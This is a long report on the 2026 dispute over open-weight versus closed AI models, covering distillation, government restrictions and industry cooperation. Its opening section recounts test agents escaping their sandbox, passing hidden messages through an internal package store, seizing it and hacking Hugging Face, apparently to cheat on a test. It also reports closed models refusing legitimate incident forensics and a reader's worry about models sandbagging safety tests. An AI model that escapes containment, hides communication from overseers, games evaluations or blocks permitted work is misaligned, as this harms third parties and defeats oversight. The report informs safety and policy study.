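The most serious incident of the summer involved an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI was measuring how well this model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit security flaws. To see their full abilities, it turned off the filters that customers face and ran the models as agents in a sandbox, isolated computers that should have had no uncontrolled route to the internet. The agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face. According to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), they were apparently trying to cheat on the test, having inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers.

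OpenAI's technical report describes many earlier warnings. The agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. In May an agent that needed a missing file left a note there for other agents, and they gradually turned the store into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an internal team had seen one of them with access it shouldn't have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded the store and it failed. OpenAI then found that the agents had taken control of it. The company removed them, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

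Agents reached the internet again the next day. They found a new flaw in Artifactory and a new way to leave messages. They then collected Hugging Face passwords and tokens that people had left exposed in public. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side on 19 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July that it was connected to the attack.

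Keeping the model private did not prevent this harm, because it came from the developer's own copy. The two claims for closed development concern outsiders who would misuse a model and rivals who would catch up. The incident also weakens the assumption that a developer who can monitor a model will do so in time. OpenAI had the logs and the alarms, but the company under attack still found out first. OpenAI says in its report that its customer guardrails would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied them to the more dangerous model in the laboratory.

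The break-in still isn't an argument for publishing weights, because a developer of open models also has to test them before release, and its agents could escape in the same way. If the weights had been public, anyone could have used agents like these to attack any company they chose. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects attackers to do this soon. OpenAI also told an audience that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Bostrom had hoped that developers would use their leads this way, though he wanted them to do so before an accident.

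#### The investigators' choice of model

Hugging Face needed AI to reconstruct the attack because the agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but these blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own computers, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

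Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms the people who secure software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Closed developers could fix much of the problem by approving investigators in advance, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But Hugging Face's second reason for using its own computers was that the logs contained working credentials, which it didn't want to send to anyone. Even an approved user of a closed model must trust the developer with such data, so better vetting can't remove this advantage of open-weight models.

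It is less clear how far the example extends to other defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replied in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff and powerful computers, whereas a hospital given the same weights might not have known how to use them.

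### How far behind the open models are

Even if nobody steals a closed model, other developers eventually publish an open-weight model that is about as good. Researchers estimate the delay by checking how long ago the best closed models reached the level of the best open-weight model.

| Measured by | Ability | Gap | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI** | General | About 3 months | October 2025 |
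| **Epoch AI** | General | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| **AISI** | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | Most of 2025 |
| **AISI** | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 |
| **Epoch AI** | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the range in its latest estimate. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so neither result shows that the models could successfully attack a well-protected company.

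The later figure, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for a successor called GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't establish that the gap had widened again by October. The measurements consistently indicate that keeping models closed has lately delayed the spread of a given hacking ability by roughly half a year, and of general ability by somewhat less. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

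If AISI's range for how long open models lag behind closed ones applied to Mythos Preview, people could expect to download a similar model between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming that it applies. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and its test results don't show whether open models will catch up as quickly as usual.

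The open models' limited ability was almost the only obstacle to misusing them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers simply asked again. One run at the simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for either version of Opus.

### Copying a model through its API

A developer's lead lasts only until rivals can copy it, and selling access to a model lets rivals distill it by training their own models on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. The accounts sent Claude over 16 million requests and received its answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more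 than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

Anthropic said it identified the developers from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure they used, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same developers. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

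The practice continued after Anthropic made its accusation public. In September, the company reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including all three it had named in February.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| **Moonshot** | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
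| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| **Zhipu** | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| **Xiaomi** | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | No figure |
| **SenseTime** | Not named | No figure |

These figures measure traffic, and it is hard to know how much models learned from it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind them. The company wrote in February that the Chinese developers' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but it didn't estimate how large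 the gap would be without distillation.

If the accusations are even roughly right, they complicate both arguments for closure. A company that sells access to its best model loses some of its lead, even though the weights never leave its computers. Distillation also copies abilities without copying safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the copied answers have little to do with those subjects. If the copier then publishes the new model's weights, no one can control the use of abilities that were first available only through an API.

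Developers can make copying harder. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, because the full version is especially useful for training, and Anthropic asks customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Not selling a model widely appears to be the surest defence against distillation, but a company with large bills can't hold back sales for long.

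### Whom a ban affects

Krikorian (2026) argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that supporters of closed models overrate the power to revoke access. That power comes from a developer's contract with its customers, so it affects only them. Krikorian writes that the people Anthropic's chief executive worries about "were never customers". They can choose from the two million open models on Hugging Face, and the companies that publish the strongest ones are mostly outside the reach of the US government.

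The Russian spies, the rocket builders in Yemen and the virologists on the reseller's platform all used Claude when they could have downloaded an open model, and some went to considerable trouble and expense to do so. Presumably they found Claude better. A ban deprives them of whatever advantage Claude has over the best model they can still use. If that model is six months behind, an effective ban sets them back by about six months.

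Krikorian is right that this benefit is smaller than the word "revoke" suggests, and it shrinks as open models improve. Many bans also don't work for long. The chikungunya platform returned within days, and by then it had other models to answer the questions Claude refused.

The best reply is that a delay can be valuable even if everyone eventually gets the technology. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and Glasswing's partners found their 10,000 flaws in about two months. Fixing flaws and getting the fixes to users takes longer. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. An attacker with that model doesn't have to discover a flaw, because the published fix reveals it. Defenders benefit from a six-month lead only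 if they get each fix onto people's computers before someone with an open-weight model can turn it into an attack.

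## July to December 2026: the dispute over open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that made the closed developers' lead look short. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and has visited Moonshot, ranked the company third in the world, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Demand was so high that within three days Moonshot ran out of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still planned to give the weights away, which would let other companies run the model for the customers it couldn't serve.

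Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives their size as 1.56 terabytes, which is a little over half a byte per weight. In the eleven days between the announcement and the release, American officials discussed banning such models, most of the American AI industry signed a letter against restrictions, and Anthropic refused to sign it.

### Officials weigh restrictions

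Parts of the US government had wanted to act against Chinese models for some time. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four measures officials considered in 2025. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese developers on its Entity List, so that American companies would need a licence to deal with them. The department also drafted rules treating their models as a supply-chain threat. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning. The president could have ordered that American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

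Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left the government, and K3 gave their opponents a reason to try again. According to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder, the White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The House Committee on Homeland Security reported that on 22 July the director of the White House science office said Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distill American models, and might have trained its own models on advanced systems it wasn't authorised to have.

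An outright ban would have been hard to enforce because anyone can copy the model files. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a quieter approach, quoted in The Decoder, in which the government need only create enough regulatory risk to make banks, hospitals and other regulated companies avoid the models. He warned against frightening the big cloud companies as well, because start-ups would then get the same models from less reputable hosts.

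David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support a ban.

### The letter and the reply

The industry letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated Friday 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the investor Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic was the only leading American developer that had not signed. Amodei published his reply on Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights.

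Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace and a developer loses control of a model once it is public. The table lists their positions on the disputed questions.

| Question | The industry letter | Amodei's reply |
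|---|---|---|
| **Does openness help people find and fix flaws?** | Yes, because many researchers can examine a model and develop safeguards | Not necessarily; the opposite is at least as likely |
| **Does wide access favour defenders?** | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Not necessarily; biology may strongly favour attackers |
| **Are closed models single points of failure?** | Yes, and relying on a few providers makes this worse | No direct answer |
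| **What should governments do about distillation?** | Leave the technique alone and use targeted laws against unlawful copying | Use targeted laws, and crack down on copying at industrial scale |
| **When should governments restrict a model?** | In response to real, demonstrated harms | According to the results of tests before release |

The signatories compare AI with open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison holds better for finding flaws than for removing them from models already in use. Outsiders with access to the weights find weaknesses and invent safeguards, and O'Brien and colleagues could test their filtering method so thoroughly because they had full control of their own models. But as Seger and colleagues pointed out in 2023, malicious users have no reason to install a safer version of a published model.

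The signatories and Amodei disagree about defenders partly because they use different examples. The signatories write about cyberattacks, where a defender with a good model can find a flaw and fix it. Amodei writes about pandemic viruses, which a capable model might help someone make from widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Both could be right about their own example. But a general-purpose model has skills in both fields, so whoever decides whether to publish it has to make one decision for both, unless a method such as filtering can separate them.

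The signatories and Amodei disagree about distillation less than the headlines suggested. The signatories object to restricting an ordinary technique that developers use to improve and check their models, and Amodei did not ask for such restrictions. He objected to campaigns like the ones Anthropic had accused Chinese developers of running. In his view, distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers build better models than their limited chip supply would otherwise allow. Neither side specified where legitimate use of another company's model ends.

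### What Amodei asked for

In the statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also opposed the narrower measure that officials were discussing, a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. He argued that this ban would protect his company from competition but do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and spies are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

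It would also do nothing about what he called his primary concern, that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train the model in secret and give it only to its army and police, so whether anyone published the weights would make no difference.

Amodei asked for three things:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
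- It should deter distillation at industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from universities and start-ups.

He comes closest to restricting open weights in the testing proposal. A compulsory test changes little unless someone can stop a model that fails it, and Anthropic had written in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. That power would let the government forbid particular open-weight models.

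The same test could also be much harder for an open model to pass. A closed model can pass with its filters and monitoring in place, but an honest test of an open model has to assume that users will remove its safeguards and retrain it, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. An open model may therefore fail where a closed model with the same knowledge of viruses passes. That is fair if the extra danger is real, but testing "open and closed alike" would be less neutral in practice than it sounds. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, called Anthropic's position ambiguous for a related reason. Amodei praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", while the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

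### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

The signatories' claim about single points of failure had a recent example. A government order in June, issued three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The order's ban on foreign nationals included those living in America, among them Anthropic employees.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the danger. The Amazon researchers whose findings prompted the order had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

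Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but if its results are right, the order did not take any ability away from attackers, because they had other models that could do the same work. Moonshot had published a coding version of K2.7 that same week.

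In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, as Bove (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models.

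The order's legal basis was doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that it required a licence for the models themselves, although foreign customers receive only a model's answers. The Commerce Department's export bureau had previously said that merely being able to access controlled information in future does not count as receiving it.

Supporters of open weights immediately used the episode to argue their case. Krikorian argued in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that export controls work only on something kept in one place. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who favours decentralised AI, argued in *The Anthropic Fable Farce* that the shutdown showed how unreliable a locked-down model is in today's world. The law firm Steptoe told other lawyers that a government order can take away a model their practice depends on. Willison thought it was reasonable for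 the July signatories to fear, after what had happened to Fable, that the government would limit open models too.

This is a good argument for keeping a capable open model in reserve, but a weaker one for the claim that open weights put their users beyond a government's reach. A company is fully protected only if it has the hardware as well as the weights. Few organisations own machines that can run a model the size of K3, so most would rent them from a cloud company, which a government can pressure. The order that the White House considered in 2025 would have done this by making hosts liable for security breaches.

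The episode also counts against closed development, for a reason the original argument overlooked. Since 2015, supporters had assumed that a careful developer would decide when to use the power to withdraw a model. In June, a government made that decision for Anthropic, on evidence that Anthropic considered trivial. The power may still be worth having, because if the Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable design a virus, almost everyone would have wanted the model withdrawn the same day.

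### People who fear catastrophe disagree

In two of the more detailed arguments from people worried about AI catastrophe, both writers expect open weights to do serious harm but do not conclude that they should be banned. Supporters of open weights sometimes assume that everyone with this worry wants a ban.

#### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025) shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter precautions against biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make such weapons would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year.

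That figure is an average over many possible years, most of which would have no extra deaths. Greenblatt put COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million and thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about a third of a percentage point, or for some of the possible pandemics to be much worse than COVID-19.

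The estimate compares a world with such open models to one in which only closed developers have them and guard them well. It also depends on how many people would attempt an attack with at least slight competence, which nobody knows. One well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings seem to. A commenter objected that real terrorists rarely choose the deadliest methods. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk, but replied that the estimated probabilities are low enough that a few attempts would produce them. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a better reason to lower the figure for 2025 models, because novices with access to them did only slightly better than novices without.

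Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that harm, open release would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than closed release of the same models. Greenblatt doubted that it would.

But Greenblatt was more afraid of AI takeover, and estimated its probability at about 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain a model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and look at the model's internal activity. They also show the public what AI can do. Greenblatt thought these benefits probably reduced the risk of takeover enough to outweigh the deaths.

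A small reduction would be enough. Greenblatt expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, or about 1.6 billion, mostly through takeover. A year of open releases would therefore offset 100,000 deaths if it lowered this larger risk by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small. An equally small increase in the risk would make matters worse, and open weights might cause one by helping outsiders build more capable AI, which the post also mentions. So the conclusion depends on which effect is judged to be bigger, and the 100,000 deaths hardly affect it.

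One reader disputed the benefits of open release, writing that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's biggest models and mostly worked with small ones. The reader argued that developers could keep most of the benefit by publishing only small models, which become dangerous later than large ones and cost less to train without virology data. Greenblatt answered that researchers did use models with 70 billion weights and would move to larger ones, but agreed that further open releases might not matter. Greenblatt also wrote that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models, as Shevlane had proposed in 2022.

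Greenblatt still did not support release. In the post, Greenblatt called it "a large tax in blood" and described publishing such a model as a unilateral and aggressive act for a company, unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. That is close to saying that release is uncooperative even when its consequences are good. Greenblatt advised campaigning neither for nor against release, and pressing companies to keep their own safety promises, remove virology from training data and support checks on synthetic DNA orders.

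The advice is also temporary. Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons. An open model that speeds up AI research gives everyone who downloads it a way to catch up. Willison mentions that Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. This suggests that the first threshold is no longer far off, though it doesn't show that Kimi K3 has passed any of them.

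#### Alexander's neutrality

Alexander had opposed OpenAI's plan to be open in 2015. In August 2026 he said he was neutral on open weights, and wrote that most AI safety organisations were quietly neutral too. He still expected open weights to be unsustainable in the long run. But he thought governments much prefer reacting to disasters to preparing for them, so asking them to act in advance takes a lot of political capital. He would use it only for dangers where acting after the first harm would be too late.

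A takeover by a superintelligence would come without warning, because a clever enough AI would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. Hacking, by contrast, would leave time to respond. Criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, and then the government would ban the models.

Alexander applied the same reasoning to biological attacks, though he was less comfortable with it there. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so he expected the first result to be something like a poisoned letter that kills two people instead of one, followed by panic and a ban.

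The best objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so nobody may try one while AI is still only a modest help. If people attempt attacks at a rate of *r* per year and the dangerous improvement takes *t* years, the chance of no attempt in that time is e^(−*rt*). With one attempt every five years on average and an improvement that takes one year, the chance of getting no warning is 82%. Alexander replies that AI would also make attacks more frequent. If it made them ten times as frequent, the chance would fall to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on AI making attacks more frequent. Alexander adds that a wave of hacking would probably alarm the government first.

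Waiting for a warning before restricting open models has two further problems that get less attention. First, investigators might not find out that AI had helped with an attack, because a person who runs an open model at home leaves no record with its developer. Second, a ban after the first attack would stop only future releases, and everyone would still have the models that were already public. Waiting is therefore safe only if the best open model at the time of the first warning is still fairly harmless, which is the reason Amodei gives for testing before release.

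One of Greenblatt's readers opposed open release outright, fearing that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, be published as harmless and then copy itself around the internet. The reader thought that even if the campaign failed, some people should call such releases a terrible idea in advance, so that others would listen to them afterwards.

Alexander also had a positive reason for patience. He compared people who own their AI to free farmers and people who rent it from a company to serfs. He thought the other ways to avoid serfdom were fewer and harder, and that supporters of open weights deserved the chance to prove him wrong about the danger.

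### What governments did next

In early June, President Trump had ordered officials to set up a way for companies to have advanced models tested before release. The White House showed the companies its framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework was voluntary, gave the government 30 days to examine a model and applied only to closed models. The framework also stated that it did not restrict open models already released. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry they might extend it to open weights.

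Exempting open-weight models is odd if the framework is meant to catch dangers in time, because advance testing matters most for models that nobody can withdraw. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer defended the framework in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying it relies on companies' goodwill and was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. That explains why it doesn't cover Chinese models, but not why it leaves out American open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

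A House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill to support American open models, on 1 September. It would direct the Commerce Department to identify and help remove obstacles to adopting these models. According to Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), who introduced the bill, the department would also have to assess the risks of leading models from hostile countries, including their safeguards against misuse and any help they give with biological or nuclear weapons, and publish comparisons with American models. The bill would not restrict anyone's use of a model. As Evans describes it, American open models would not have to pass a similar assessment to receive help.

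The government meanwhile discouraged Chinese models without banning them:

- An order made public in October excluded DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports.
- In November, officials considered requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* calls this a "name and shame" campaign.
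- The same month, two Republican committee chairmen in the House recommended keeping Chinese models out of all federal systems, federal contract work and the most sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

The chairmen's investigators had found that American companies chose Chinese models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that no American open model competed with them on those qualities. The investigators proposed a national programme that would give developers of American open models public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. The two chairmen will lose their posts in January, when the Democrats take control of the House.

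The pressure had some effect on individual companies. Cursor, an American coding service that had built one of its models on a version of Kimi, told the investigators that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of the political risk. But overall use of Chinese models kept growing. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models, were all Chinese. Reuters found an Alibaba model on a US government website, where it helped people search proposed regulations.

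The US government did more about the chips used to train the models. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries. After a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, members of both parties pushed for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The government had moved further on chip controls than on Amodei's other two requests. These controls can slow the training of the next Kimi model, but they don't affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

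Two proposals from outside government tried to combine open release with testing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would make every model, wherever it comes from, pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before anyone could sell it in America. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* would give closed developers the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can work together on security and against distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had judged the risks acceptable. The institute admits that there may be only a narrow range of models strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and still safe to publish.

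The European Union's AI Act already covered both open and closed models. The EU's powers to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA. The Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they are capable enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

China's official line favoured openness throughout. Beijing's city government celebrated K3 as the world's largest open-source model. In September the state newspaper Global Times published *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, which accused Congress of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the dangers of foreign ones. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Chinese state pays for this openness. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell who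 also works for Google DeepMind, writes that the rise of China's open developers looks like industrial policy, and points out that somebody has to pay for the hardware and energy that training requires. If the state is paying, Moonshot can keep giving its models away even if it makes no profit, and American limits on who may use them would do little to stop it.

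## Whether closed developers have cooperated with one another

The case for closed development assumes that a developer with a lead will use it to be careful. When Bostrom made that case in 2016, he had no evidence about how a leading developer would use its lead. Since then, the closed developers have promised to help one another, tested one another's models and, in the autumn of 2026, delayed some of their own training. They have also kept releasing stronger models every month or two.

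### What cooperation requires

Cooperation in the game-theoretic sense doesn't require companies to stop competing. Askell and colleagues had no objection to developers competing for customers, provided that none of them cut its safety work to get ahead. They also thought a single-round game makes cooperation look harder than it is, because real developers interact repeatedly, and one that cheats now can expect the others to stop cooperating later.

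With the payoffs used earlier, two developers get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both release, and a developer that releases alone gets 4. Suppose that after one of them releases, the other releases in every later round. The first to release gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. If there is always a chance *w* of another round, the expected number of later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is therefore better if 2*w*/(1 − *w*) is more than 1, which is true when *w* is above one third.

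Secrecy makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the rival takes an extra round to notice, the cheat collects the extra point twice, and *w* has to be above about 0.58 for cooperation to hold. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a single round, because the winner might not have to face the others again. Developers would then have the least reason to hold back during the period when their models were becoming most dangerous.

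An agreement also has to be clear enough for people to tell when someone has broken it. Askell and colleagues compared how two industries tried to regulate themselves. The American nuclear industry set up an institute that inspects power plants and spreads good practice, and most observers think it has worked better than a similar programme in the chemical industry. This may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear institute and impose real penalties.

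### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The strongest promise of cooperation is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions.

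A company that meant this promise would not much mind losing to a careful rival, so in the race models it would have low enmity and little reason to cut corners. But the promise would require nothing of OpenAI until the trigger was met, and OpenAI would decide both whether it had been met and whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help. In the same document, OpenAI insisted that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because it thought a group that only argued for safety would have too little influence.

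Some years later, OpenAI still cited the Charter's clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had arranged its incentives to produce a good outcome. The clause is missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026. Altman instead expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they had solved serious safety problems. Under the Charter, OpenAI would let someone else finish first, whereas under the new principles everybody might wait for a while and then carry on competing.

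Altman promised in the same post to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not mention the promise to assist a rival. The omission matters more now than in 2018, because the Charter's condition for assisting a rival no longer looks remote. Anthropic's best public model ranks above OpenAI's, and OpenAI employees talk about AI improving itself within two years. Anthropic regards itself as safety-conscious, but the two companies still compete for the same customers.

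### Sharing safety work

Developers have done better at sharing research on safety. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It does publish much of its safety research, including experiments in which its own models behaved badly. This is roughly the division Bostrom had recommended.

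In practice, safety research can't always be separated cleanly from what companies withhold. A company that fully described how it filters dangerous biology out of its training data would also be describing the data, which Biderman had found the big companies unwilling to do. Under a policy of sharing safety research and withholding the rest, the developer decides what counts as safety research.

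In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

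This was real cooperation, though the companies risked little beyond some embarrassment. Both tested models that were already on sale, so neither learned much about what the other was building or gave up any of its lead. A company can learn from tests like these that its rival takes safety seriously, but not whether the rival is about to start a training run that it ought to postpone.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

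By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for help with that problem. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A few days later Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

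On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that society might need "the option to buy time", and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

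*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces a count of signatures from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| **OpenAI** | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
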